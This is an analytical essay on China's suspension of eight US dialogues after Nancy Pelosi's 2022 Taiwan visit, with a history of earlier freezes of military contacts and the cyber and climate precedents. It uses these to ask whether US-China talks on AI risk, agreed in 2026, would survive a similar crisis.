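# China's 2022 suspension of dialogues with the United States, and what it suggests for AI safety talks

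## The Taiwan dispute and the channels open in mid-2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei, Taiwan, on 2 August 2022 and left the following evening. On 5 August China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight countermeasures, which cancelled three military dialogues with the United States and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and migration. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open talks on the risks of artificial intelligence. China's response in 2022 raises the question of whether those talks would continue through a similar crisis.

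### One China, two readings

Taiwan is a self-governed island of 23 million people off China's south-eastern coast. Japan ruled it from 1895 to 1945, when the Republic of China (ROC), then the government of all China, took it over. In 1949 the Communist Party won the civil war on the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China (PRC), and the ROC government retreated to Taiwan. The United States continued to recognise the ROC as China's legal government until 1979, and for much of that time had a treaty to defend it.

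Beijing holds to what it calls the one-China principle, that there is one China, Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and the PRC government alone represents the whole. On the day Pelosi arrived, the Communist Party's Taiwan Work Office called the island an internal affair that "allows no external interference" (Xinhua, *Taiwan Work Office of CPC Central Committee issues statement on Pelosi's visit*, 2022). Chinese officials place Taiwan first among the country's "core interests", their term for matters on which they say they will not compromise.

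The American one-China policy differs from Beijing's one-China principle, despite the similar name. Washington recognises the PRC as the sole legal government of China, but it only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. “One-China” Policy and Taiwan* (2025) distinguishes this acknowledgement from endorsement.

These formulas come from three joint communiqués. The first came out of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China. In it, the United States said it did not challenge the view, held by Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait, that there is one China, and reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement. The second, of December 1978, set the terms for diplomatic relations and let Americans keep "cultural, commercial, and other unofficial relations" with the people of Taiwan. The negotiators could not agree on American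 arms sales to Taiwan, so they left the issue aside, and the two governments returned to it in the third communiqué, of 17 August 1982. In that one, the United States said that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales, that sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually.

Congress backed Taiwan in the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which says that the United States will supply the island with the arms it needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". It also declares any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force, boycott or embargo a matter of grave concern. The Act keeps relations formally unofficial by routing them through a nonprofit corporation, the American Institute in Taiwan. Unlike the communiqués, which are commitments by the executive branch, the Act is a statute. Before the third communiqué came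 out, President Reagan had the institute's head, James Lilley, give Taiwan's president six oral assurances, among them that Washington had set no date for ending arms sales and had not agreed to consult Beijing about them.

Both governments can therefore cite the 1982 communiqué against each other. Beijing complains that Washington promised to reduce arms sales to Taiwan but never stopped them. Washington treats that promise as conditional on China's stated policy of peaceful reunification. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China 201 Taiwan Policy Framework* (2026), the American view has been that China failed to reduce the threat to Taiwan and at times increased it, so the Act requires the sales to continue. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) records that US administrations named the communiqués and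 the Act as the guides to their policy until 2020, and have since put the Act first and added the Six Assurances. American officials regard this as a fuller description of the same policy. Chinese officials accuse Washington of hollowing out the one-China principle, and the new wording could plausibly feed that complaint.

### Why a Speaker's visit meant different things

The Biden administration based its case on the separation of powers. At a White House briefing on 1 August, the day before Pelosi landed, National Security Council spokesman John Kirby said that Congress is an independent branch of government and that the Speaker makes her own decisions about travel (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2022). President Biden had told President Xi Jinping the same by telephone the week before. Kirby added that an earlier Speaker, Newt Gingrich, had visited Taiwan in 1997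 without incident. He also said that American policy had not changed and that the United States still did not support Taiwan's independence.

That was a defence of Pelosi's right to go, but it did not support the trip. Biden had said in July that the US military thought the trip was not a good idea. Kirby told reporters that national security officials had given Pelosi "context, analysis, facts" and that the president had not spoken to her about the trip. Reporters asked why the White House could not simply say that it disagreed, and Kirby answered that approving or disapproving was not how it worked. Asked whether the president would also stay silent if a senior lawmaker planned to visit Moscow or North Korea, Kirby said he would be consistent. On the day Pelosi arrived, the White House still said that the trip "was the Speaker's decision".

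Beijing rejected the constitutional argument. Qin Gang, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, protested on 2 August that Congress is "part of the US government" and must have no official contacts with Taiwan, according to the ministry's *Ambassador Qin Gang Lodges Stern Demarche and Strong Protest to the US* (2022). China's embassy in Cyprus said that the executive, the legislature and the courts must all follow the foreign policy to which the US government has committed itself, and that Pelosi was second in line to the presidency, in a statement the Cyprus Mail published as *Chinese embassy in Cyprus Pelosi’s visit to Taiwan a gross interference* (2022). Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said that the visit had "upgraded substantive exchanges" between Washington and Taipei and that a responsible United States would have stopped it. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying’s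 Regular Press Conference on August 5, 2022*, she also asked how Americans would feel if one of their states seceded and a foreign power armed it.

Kirby was right that a president cannot forbid a Speaker to travel, but Beijing's complaint was about what the visit amounted to, and on that point the American case was weaker than US officials admitted. The arrangement since 1979 depends on US relations with Taiwan being unofficial, yet the Office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi's *Pelosi, Congressional Delegation Statement on Visit to Taiwan* (2022) announced "the first official visit to Taiwan" by a Speaker in 25 years, while also saying that the trip "in no way contradicts" US policy. She flew in on a US Air Force plane, which Kirby called commonplace for a Speaker. However, members of Congress had been visiting Taiwan for years, some of them earlier in 2022, and Beijing had not broken off talks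 each time. It reacted differently in August because of Pelosi's rank.

An American president can promise his own restraint but not that of Congress, and Beijing does not accept this as an excuse when Congress acts. This is a problem for anyone designing a dialogue between the two countries.

Kirby expected China to retaliate. His examples were missile launches near Taiwan, large air incursions, crossings of the median line in the strait, publicised exercises and new legal claims over the strait. He did not list cancelled dialogues, though he asked Beijing more than once to keep lines of communication open.

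### Who was talking to whom

Senior American and Chinese officials spoke often that summer. Besides the call between Biden and Xi, Kirby counted half a dozen recent high-level conversations in which the national security adviser, the secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had explained the American position on Taiwan. Lower-level contact was much rarer. Contacts between the two militaries peaked at 41 in 2014 and did not exceed 20 in any year of the first Trump administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). The two defence establishments had had a secure telephone link since 2008, but some observers thought the Chinese side was reluctant to use it.

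The steadiest of the three military dialogues on the August list was the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT), a regular policy meeting between the two defence ministries that dates from 2006. Officials use it mainly to plan the year's other military exchanges, so cancelling it removes the meeting where they would do that planning. The participants are senior officials a few ranks below the ministers. According to the Department of Defense's *Readout of U.S. - PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2021), Michael Chase, the deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, led the American side at the 16th round, on 28 and 29 September 2021, and Major General Huang Xueping, of the office that handles the foreign contacts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), led the Chinese side.

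The two sides had held sixteen rounds since 2006, or about one a year. The 2021 round took place by video, and they had last met in person in January 2020, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks*. By the time of Pelosi's trip, more than ten months had passed since the 2021 round without another.

Meetings under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) have a narrower purpose. Officers from both sides review unsafe encounters between their ships and aircraft, go over the rules of behaviour at sea and in the air, and discuss how to prevent further incidents. The channel was already fragile. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not appear for a scheduled video session, and the American commander said that China "does not honor its agreements" (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime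 and Aviation Safety Dialogue*, 2020). The Chinese navy blamed the Americans. The next session was held by video from 14 to 16 December 2021, according to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024).

The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the talks. The South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese officers urged the United States to stop sending ships and aircraft to the South China Sea entirely, calling them the source of the danger. The Americans had come to discuss how ships and aircraft could pass each other safely. Both topics concern safety in some sense, but the second is the only one operational officers can do much about.

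The Theater Commanders Talk was not taking place when Beijing cancelled it. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022), a US Air Force translation of the Chinese announcement, describes it only as a "phone call" between the two sides' theater leaders, although the name suggests a standing forum. The American caller would have been Admiral John Aquilino, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, who had a standing request to speak to the commanders of China's Eastern and Southern Theater Commands. In March 2023 he said he had waited a year and a half for an answer: "I've not received a 'no'" (Defense News, *US, Chinese commands in Pacific aren’t talking, says Indo-Pacific boss*, 2023). That dates the start of the silence to about September 2021, nearly a year before Beijing announced the cancellation. His figure is a round one, but CBS News also described a call in September 2024 as the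 first between commanders at that level for several years.

The civilian work was more varied. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, led climate talks with his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, and the two governments had agreed at the 2021 Glasgow climate conference to set up a working group on cutting emissions during the 2020s. Police, prosecutors and immigration officers handled the remaining contacts. Legal assistance means that authorities in one country gather evidence or serve papers for a criminal case in the other. Repatriation means that China takes back citizens whom the United States has ordered to leave. Counternarcotics work was largely about fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and the Chinese chemicals from which traffickers make it. Such casework does not produce a numbered series of meetings, so its level of activity in mid-2022 is harder to judge from outside than that of the military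 talks.

### Linkage and compartmentalization

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. China did this in 2018, when it limited military contacts after an American arms sale to Taiwan and US sanctions on the PLA's equipment department. According to the Congressional Research Service, China usually makes such moves to signal displeasure and press Washington to change its policy, most often on arms sales.

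Compartmentalization, the opposite practice, means keeping cooperation on one issue going whatever happens on the others. For example, naval officers might meet on schedule to discuss near-collisions in the same week that their governments trade protests over Taiwan. Kirby was asking for something like this when he said that lines of communication should stay open even if Pelosi went.

The United States, like China, has sometimes practiced linkage rather than compartmentalization. It suspended military ties after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, and in 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise, citing Chinese conduct in the South China Sea. Some American analysts want more linkage, with talks offered as a reward for cooperation and withdrawn when they yield little. Others think even slow dialogues are worth having because they bring predictability.

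Chinese officials would also dispute the definition's premise that Taiwan is "a different issue". Qin called the one-China principle "the political foundation of China-US relations". Taken literally, this means a dispute over Taiwan could disrupt talks on any subject, including climate and drug cases. But Beijing has not always acted on that literal reading. It tolerated earlier congressional visits, and its officers attended the maritime safety talks of December 2021 while American arms sales to Taiwan continued.

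## Earlier freezes of contacts, 1989 to 2021

Beijing had been less tolerant of arms sales in earlier years. It called off military meetings four times between 2007 and 2011 after the White House notified Congress of new weapons for Taiwan, the formal step that precedes a large sale. It also froze contacts over a visa, a bombing and a criminal indictment. Washington froze contacts twice, each time for longer than any Chinese freeze with a known end.

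Most of the dates below come from the January 2015 edition, the last, of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. In it, the analyst Shirley Kan logged visits, talks and incidents since 1993. The table starts each freeze in the month of the trigger or of the first cancelled event. The log seldom gives a formal end, so the table ends each freeze in the month when the two sides again held a comparable meeting.

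| Trigger | Who froze | What stopped | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen Square crackdown | United States | All military contacts and arms sales | June 1989 | November 1993 | 53 |
| US visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui | China | A visit by China's air force chief, cut short; no further contacts in the log until 31 August | May 1995 | August 1995 | 3 |
| NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | China | Military contacts; US Navy port calls in Hong Kong | May 1999 | January 2000 | 8 |
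| Collision of a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan | United States | Ship and aircraft visits; senior defence talks | April 2001 | December 2002 | 20 |
| Taiwan arms sales | China | The annual MMCA meeting; some Hong Kong port calls | October 2007 | February 2008 | 4 |
| Taiwan arms sales | China | Some military exchanges; talks on weapons proliferation | October 2008 | about April 2009 | about 6 |
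| Taiwan arms sales | China | Some military exchanges; deputy ministers' talks on security and arms control | January 2010 | January 2011 | 12 |
| Taiwan arms sales | China | A visit by the US Pacific commander; two joint exercises | September 2011 | December 2011 | 3 |
| US indictment of five PLA hackers | China | A working group on cybersecurity | May 2014 | none by January 2015 | more than 7 |

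Eight of the nine freezes have an end date. From shortest to longest, they lasted 3, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20 and 53 months, with a median of 7 months. The gaps between the end of one freeze and the start of the next were 18, 45, 15, 58, 8, 9, 8 and 29 months, with a median of 16.5 months. The median time from the start of one freeze to the start of the next was 27.5 months.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a freeze. The episodes of 1995, 2007 and 2011 were short, and relatively little was cancelled. Without them, the median length rises from 7 months to 12 and the median gap from 16.5 months to 40. If only the six Chinese freezes with end dates count, the median length falls to 5 months.

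The end date of the 2008 freeze is partly a guess. The table uses 1 April 2009, when Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in London to improve military ties. If the freeze lasted until General Xu Caihou visited the United States that October, it ran for 12 months and the overall median rises to 10 months.

The log also ends too early to include China's 2018 limits on military contacts, or the maritime safety session its officers missed in December 2020. The next session took place a year later, and counting that gap as a 12-month freeze would make the median 8 months. With so few cases, we can draw only the rough conclusion that Chinese freezes of military talks usually lasted months rather than years.

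The gaps between freezes are even harder to generalise from. Almost five years passed without a freeze before October 2007, and then four began within four years. Their timing followed that of American arms sales to Taiwan. From 2008, Presidents Bush and Obama held back pending sales and then notified Congress of them all on one day. The average gap therefore depends as much on when Washington notified Congress as on how readily Beijing froze contacts.

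### What carried on during a freeze

China rarely stopped all contact during these freezes. On 30 January 2010, the day after Obama notified Congress of five arms sales to Taiwan, Beijing said it would postpone "partial" military exchanges. The aircraft carrier USS Nimitz still called at Hong Kong in February, and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that month that he knew of no activity under way that China had called off. A Pentagon official went to Beijing in April to discuss Americans missing from past wars. Admiral Robert Willard, the head of US Pacific Command, followed in May, when a Chinese rear admiral berated the visitors for America's faults.

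The PLA mostly declined to arrange new visits. The most prominent was one by Defense Secretary Robert Gates, whom it declined to host in June 2010. It finally hosted him in January 2011, according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2013), an earlier edition of the same report. Arms sales may not have been the only reason for the refusal. South Korea had announced on 20 May that North Korea, which China supported, had sunk a South Korean warship, and the timing was awkward for a visit by an American defence secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing may have found it useful to blame the sales. If so, the trigger a government names is not always its whole motive, and this caveat applies to the first column of the table.

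China gave safety talks no special protection. In October 2007 it refused the annual MMCA meeting, and in November it refused two American minesweepers in distress entry to Hong Kong. But that same month it received Gates in Beijing and agreed in principle to a telephone link between the defence ministries, which the Americans had wanted for years. If China had put safety first, it would have done the opposite. Beijing seems to have chosen refusals that would annoy the US Navy, even though the navy was the service keenest on engagement.

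An open channel did not guarantee an answer either. No freeze was in force when the two planes collided in April 2001, and the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had met many of China's senior officers. But neither the Foreign Ministry nor the PLA would return his calls immediately after the collision.

None of these freezes ended the arms sales. Kan describes a cycle in which the PLA suspends contacts, blames American "obstacles" and then uses the timing of resumed contacts as leverage. The obstacles include the arms sales, US reconnaissance flights and the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, and Washington had given up none of them by 2015. China may have influenced the timing of sales, since Obama notified Congress of no major ones in 2009, his first year in office. But a new president had other reasons to avoid a quarrel with Beijing that year, and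 the five notifications in January 2010 suggest a delay rather than a concession.

### Contacts that Washington cut

The United States imposed the longest freeze in the table. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, it suspended military contacts and arms sales, and Congress wrote the sanctions into law the next year. An assistant secretary of defense, Chas Freeman, renewed contacts in November 1993. The arms ban remained, and the two militaries did not recover the closeness of the 1980s, when Americans sold the PLA helicopters, torpedoes and artillery-locating radars. An end date in the table therefore means only that meetings resumed.

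In 2001 an American plane damaged in a collision with a Chinese fighter landed on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. A Pentagon memo of 30 April set out a suspension of all contacts with the Chinese military. The White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead limited contacts and approved them case by case. The Defense Consultative Talks, then the most senior regular meeting between the two defence establishments, did not resume until December 2002. However, officers from both sides met on Guam in September 2001, under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, to discuss how to avoid another collision. Washington had cut visits but kept this safety channel open, roughly as American officials would later ask Beijing to do.

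Congress has also closed or narrowed channels without a crisis. In 1994 the two governments set up a commission on converting defence industries to civilian work. Members of Congress feared that it would subsidise companies tied to the PLA, and Defense Secretary William Perry ended it in July 1996. A 1999 law forbids military contacts that would inappropriately expose the PLA to any of twelve areas, including nuclear operations and advanced logistics. Chinese officers cite that law when they blame the United States for poor military ties.

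### The cyber working group

The cybersecurity working group in the last row of the table is the closest precedent for the AI talks of 2026, because it was also a new dialogue on a digital technology. John Kerry, then secretary of state, announced in April 2013 that China had agreed to the group, and it met in July and December that year. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of a PLA hacking unit for stealing trade secrets from American companies, and China suspended the group.

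Military contacts continued during the dispute. Four Chinese ships joined a large American-led naval exercise off Hawaii in the summer of 2014. From July to November, two other new working groups met five times and produced memoranda on giving notice of major military activities and on safe behaviour at sea and in the air. Those groups were no older than the cyber group, so its newness does not explain why China suspended it. China probably did so because of the group's subject, since the indictments accused Chinese officers of the conduct that the group existed to discuss. The suspension was therefore not linkage, and it shows that a dialogue can also fail over its own subject, even when relations elsewhere are tolerable.

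### Norway, South Korea and Australia

China has suspended contacts with smaller countries for longer. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave its Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident, and Beijing broke off ministerial contacts and trade negotiations with Norway for six years. The Norwegian government replied that the committee was independent, much as the White House would later say of Pelosi, but China did not accept the argument in either case. The two governments restored relations in December 2016 with a joint statement in which Norway said it would not support actions that undermined China's core interests, though it did not disown the prize.

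South Korea agreed in July 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. China suspended defence contacts and put pressure on South Korean businesses until October 2017, when the two governments announced that they would repair relations. South Korea kept the battery already in place, but shortly before the announcement its foreign minister had said that the government was not considering further THAAD batteries, membership of an American missile defence network or a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan.

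Australia conceded the least. After it called in April 2020 for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, Chinese ministers stopped taking their Australian counterparts' calls, and in May 2021 Beijing suspended a formal economic dialogue. Ministers met again in June 2022, weeks after Australia elected a new government. That government softened its tone but kept the main policies China had complained about.

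All three freezes lasted longer than China's longest completed freeze of military contacts with the United States, which was 12 months. The comparison is rough because these disputes affected whole relationships and trade was part of the pressure. Still, Beijing could go six years without meeting Norwegian ministers and lose little, but it could not avoid the US Navy, which operates close to China's coast.

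### The climate oasis

When Kerry returned to these questions as climate envoy in 2021, his first condition for working with Beijing was to separate climate from the rest of the relationship, according to the Asia Society. Zhao Lijian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, dismissed the idea early on. The news report *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* lists trade, human rights and the origins of COVID-19 among the disputes that Washington wanted to keep out of the climate talks.

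Foreign Minister Wang Yi answered him by video link on 1 September 2021. Wang said the Americans hoped climate cooperation could be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 2 September 2021* (2021), which cites the official Chinese transcript, reports that he called it "impossible" to separate the two countries' climate work from their wider relations. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2021), Wang blamed an American "strategic miscalculation" for the state of relations, said it was up to Washington to act, and urged it to stop treating China as a threat and a rival.

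The American argument is sound but limited. Emissions from either country warm both, so a quarrel over Taiwan or trade does not make a climate agreement any less useful to either side. Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told US lawmakers that July that climate and human rights were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out", as CNN (2021) reported. But Pershing also said that the talks had so far avoided sensitive matters such as reports, which Beijing denies, of Uyghur forced labour in China's solar panel industry. Forced labour in that industry is both a climate and a human rights issue, so the two subjects could be kept separate only while nobody raised it. Kerry also told Wang on the same call that Washington wanted China to do more on climate. To Beijing, that made climate cooperation look like something the Americans wanted and might make concessions to get.

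Wang's position was an old one. In a 1999 study summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the Center for Naval Analyses found the two countries' approaches to military exchanges "diametrically opposed". The Americans began with lower-level contacts and hoped to work up to strategic agreement, whereas the Chinese wanted strategic agreement before specific activities. Someone who takes the Chinese approach will see little point in continuing a working group while the leaders disagree.

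American officials have not always argued for fully separating military contacts from the overall relationship either. In January 2011 Michael Schiffer, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said that neither side should use these contacts as a reward or punishment, but also that nobody should view them as separate.

Climate talks continued after Wang's warning, and about two months later the two governments agreed in Glasgow to set up their working group on emissions, although relations had hardly improved. Beijing suspended climate cooperation eleven months after the call, in response to Pelosi's visit.

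## The eight measures of 5 August 2022

In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained of Pelosi's visit in one sentence and then listed eight items that would stop. It gave no separate reason for any item, no end date and no terms for resuming. The military items came first, and the ministry used a different verb for them than for the rest. Climate talks came last. The last column of the table below follows the Chinese original, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute printed beside its translation.

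| No. | Verb | Channel | What stops, in the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancel | Theater Commanders Talk | Arranging a phone call between theater leaders |
| 2 | Cancel | Defense Policy Coordination Talks | A working meeting of the defence ministries |
| 3 | Cancel | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | A meeting under the agreement |
| 4 | Suspend | Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Cooperation |
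| 5 | Suspend | Legal assistance in criminal matters | Cooperation |
| 6 | Suspend | Action against transnational crime | Cooperation |
| 7 | Suspend | Counternarcotics | Cooperation |
| 8 | Suspend | Climate change | Talks |

The Chinese text uses *quxiao*, the ordinary verb for calling off an appointment, for the military items. For the other five it uses *zanting*, which means to stop for the time being and implies that the activity will start again. Beijing cancelled particular military events and left the arrangements behind them in place, although "cancelled" sounds more final in English. It called off meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement, for example, without renouncing the agreement. Cancelling the commanders' call committed it to even less, since it had not been arranging that call anyway. The ministry could only pause police cooperation, because there was no next meeting to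 call off.

Climate fits this explanation less well, because Kerry and Xie also held meetings, and the ministry could have cancelled the next one instead of suspending the talks. It may have wanted an easier way back on climate than on military matters, but the choice of verb is weak evidence for that. The verb also did not determine how long a halt lasted, since the commanders held their "cancelled" call in September 2024.

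Foreign Ministry spokespeople did not explain the two verbs at their briefings on 5, 8 and 10 August. They came closest on 8 August, when a Bloomberg reporter asked which lines of communication would stay open. The spokesman, Wang Wenbin, named none. He said dialogue needed sincerity first, and told Washington to correct its mistakes, stop supporting separatists, stop playing the "Taiwan card" and honour the one-China principle "with real actions". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the exchange in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on August 8, 2022* (2022). The defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, was no more specific, writing the same day that "the bottom line cannot be broken", in a statement quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *China defends ditching US talks, says Washington must bear ‘serious consequences’* (2022).

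None of these demands was for a specific act that Washington could perform and Beijing could check, so Beijing remained the only judge of whether Washington had met them. It could refuse talks for years, or it could resume them the following month without having to show that it had won anything.

### The exercises and the sanctions

The military part of Beijing's response was more conspicuous than the list. On 4 August, the day after Pelosi left Taiwan, the PLA began live-fire exercises in six zones around the island. More than 100 warplanes and 10 warships took part over the first two days, according to Chinese figures in Associated Press' *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022). Japan believed four missiles had flown over Taiwan and protested that five others had landed in its exclusive economic zone, the waters where it claims rights to fish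 and seabed resources. The exercises were due to end on 7 August, but the PLA extended them and declared them complete on 10 August.

Beijing also sanctioned Pelosi and her immediate family on the day it issued the list, according to Zhang Yunbi's *China unveils sanctions on US over visit* (2022). The Associated Press called the sanctions mainly symbolic. Earlier that week, China had stopped exporting natural sand to Taiwan and importing some Taiwanese farm produce, according to *China unveils measures to counter visit* (2022), a China Daily report reposted on the audio platform Ximalaya.

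China put military and commercial pressure on Taiwan, while it cut off some talks with the United States and sanctioned one American politician. The military exercises ended within a week, but the eight measures had no end date, so they were the part of the response that still affected Washington afterwards.

### What Beijing left alone

None of the eight measures covered trade, investment or finance. They also did not cover embassies or contact between the presidents, the foreign ministers or the most senior defence officials.

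Kirby told reporters the same day that senior officers could still talk if they needed to, and that even tactical-level contact remained possible, according to Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022). Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counted four senior channels as "possibly still functioning": Biden with Xi, national security adviser Jake Sullivan with the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin with Defence Minister Wei Fenghe, and General Mark Milley with General Li Zuocheng, his counterpart on the Chinese joint staff. Stokes told Xue (2022), in *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan*, that the lower-level talks Beijing had cancelled were more scripted, but better at building mutual understanding over time.

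Channels that China left off the list did not necessarily keep working. According to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US*, Politico reported on 5 August that top Chinese officers had not returned calls from their American counterparts that week, citing three people familiar with the matter. The foreign ministers did have some contact. Blinken (2022), in *Joint Press Conference with Foreign Secretary Enrique Manalo*, said he had put the American position to Wang Yi directly on 5 August, at a summit they were both attending in Cambodia.

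The best evidence that Beijing was selective came three weeks later, in finance. Chinese companies that sell shares in New York mostly use auditors based in mainland China or Hong Kong. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up to inspect such auditors, had faced Chinese obstruction for more than a decade. Most other countries had reached agreements with American regulators since 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

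A law Congress passed in 2020 would bar the companies concerned from trading on American markets if the board found for three consecutive years that Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections. The board made the first such finding in 2021 and had to decide again by the end of 2022.

On 26 August 2022 China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), on audit inspections. PCAOB (2022) described three concessions. The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese authorities, its inspectors could see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone who had worked on the audits. The board's chair, Erica Williams, stressed that this access existed only on paper, and told her inspectors to be ready to test it by mid-September.

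These are large concessions from a government that had spent the month complaining about American disregard for its sovereignty. The regulators had presumably been negotiating since well before Pelosi's trip, so the signing does not show new goodwill. But Beijing chose to sign while it was withholding much other cooperation. According to *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022), a Chinese climate expert explained the suspension of climate talks by saying that political trust was a fundamental premise of any cooperation between the two countries. The audit agreement is hard to reconcile with that claim, because the two governments signed it on 26 August, when trust was no higher than it had been on the 5th.

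### Who was punishing whom

American officials said the measures harmed everyone, including China. Kirby called it irresponsible to cut off talks at a tense moment. In Manila on 6 August, Blinken said that suspending climate cooperation "doesn't punish the United States; it punishes the world", and developing countries most of all. He also accused Beijing of holding global problems hostage to a bilateral dispute. He said that the military channels helped both sides avoid misunderstandings and that police cooperation kept people safe in both countries.

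White House officials were less forthcoming about the trip itself. Reporters asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether Pelosi bore any blame for the rupture and whether her message had been worth it. She repeated that the Speaker had every right to go, and said Pelosi should address the impact of her own travel. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre, August 5, 2022* (2022), she also said the administration had expected China to take such steps. Washington made one gesture of restraint that week by postponing a long-planned test of a Minuteman III intercontinental missile. Hua Chunying replied that the word "responsible" sounded awkward when Americans applied it to themselves, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

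Beijing answered the climate charge at a Foreign Ministry press conference on 10 August. A reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV attributed the "punishes the world" line to both Kerry and Blinken and asked spokesperson Wang Wenbin for a response. Wang said that the United States would bear all the consequences of the halt. He said China would stay in the multilateral climate negotiations and keep its targets of peaking carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality before 2060. He then pointed out that the US Supreme Court had just limited the federal government's power to curb greenhouse gases and that Washington had imposed sanctions on Chinese solar companies (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*, 2022).

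Wang had a point against Blinken's claim that China was suspending "all climate cooperation" and refusing to engage on the climate crisis, since the list halted only bilateral talks. But the multilateral negotiations had relied on those talks. Work between Kerry and Xie had helped make the 2015 Paris agreement possible, and the two countries together produce nearly 40% of emissions from fossil fuels, according to the Associated Press. Suspending the bilateral talks could therefore do some damage even if China kept all its international commitments.

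Beijing defended the list as a whole by arguing that the measures were proportionate and that the United States was to blame. Wang Yi called them "firm, strong and measured" at a press conference on 5 August, reported by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022), and the spokespeople preferred "proportionate". None of them said how they judged proportion. If the offence was a violation of sovereignty, as they said, almost any response short of force would count as proportionate. Wang Wenbin also said that American provocation had compelled China to act. Even if that explains why Beijing responded, it doesn't explain why the response covered drugs and climate but not audits.

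The case for cancelling the military talks was stronger. China Daily (2022) quoted a commentator surnamed Meng, who said that years of communication between the two militaries had not made Washington keep its one-China commitment, and that the US military had guaranteed the security of Pelosi's trip. She did fly in on an Air Force plane. The military talks therefore had some connection with Beijing's grievance, whereas nobody claimed that American drug investigators had been involved in the trip.

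### Why these eight

Chinese officials spoke openly of punishment. Wang Yi said the response would warn the perpetrator and punish "Taiwan independence" forces. Punishment best explains the drug and repatriation measures, because Washington made most of the requests in those areas. It doesn't explain the commanders' call measure well, because the call wasn't taking place anyway and halting it punished nobody.

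The decision makes more sense as a signal of resolve. Chinese officials had spent four months warning Washington, at several levels, that they would not sit by if Pelosi visited Taiwan. "We said it and we mean it," Wang Wenbin told reporters on 10 August. A government that has warned so publicly loses credibility if it then does nothing, and halting a list of talks, some of them dormant, let Beijing act while giving up little.

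But a signal that is easy to send is also a weak one, because a government with no intention of going further could send it too. The missiles gave Washington better evidence of how far China would go over Taiwan than the list did.

Beijing may also have wanted something it could offer to restore later. Kan described how the PLA used the timing of resumed contacts as leverage in earlier freezes, and a verb that means "stop for the time being" suits that purpose. But in August Beijing did not say what it wanted in return for resuming contacts, and demands as broad as correcting one's mistakes are a weak basis for bargaining. Beijing may have made them to put off the bargaining until tempers cooled. If so, the evidence would be in what it asked for when it resumed each channel.

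Beijing also had a domestic audience. The Communist Party was due to hold a congress later in 2022 at which observers expected Xi to win a third term as leader. The economy was stumbling, and the party had been stoking nationalism, according to the Associated Press. Its reporters heard tourists on the Chinese coast chant "Let's take Taiwan back", and one said that the government's response made people feel their country was powerful. Domestic politics would help explain why Beijing published a list at all, since it could have stopped most of these channels by not answering, as it had with Aquilino. But domestic politics explains little about the choice of items, because few members of the public probably had views on channels such as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement.

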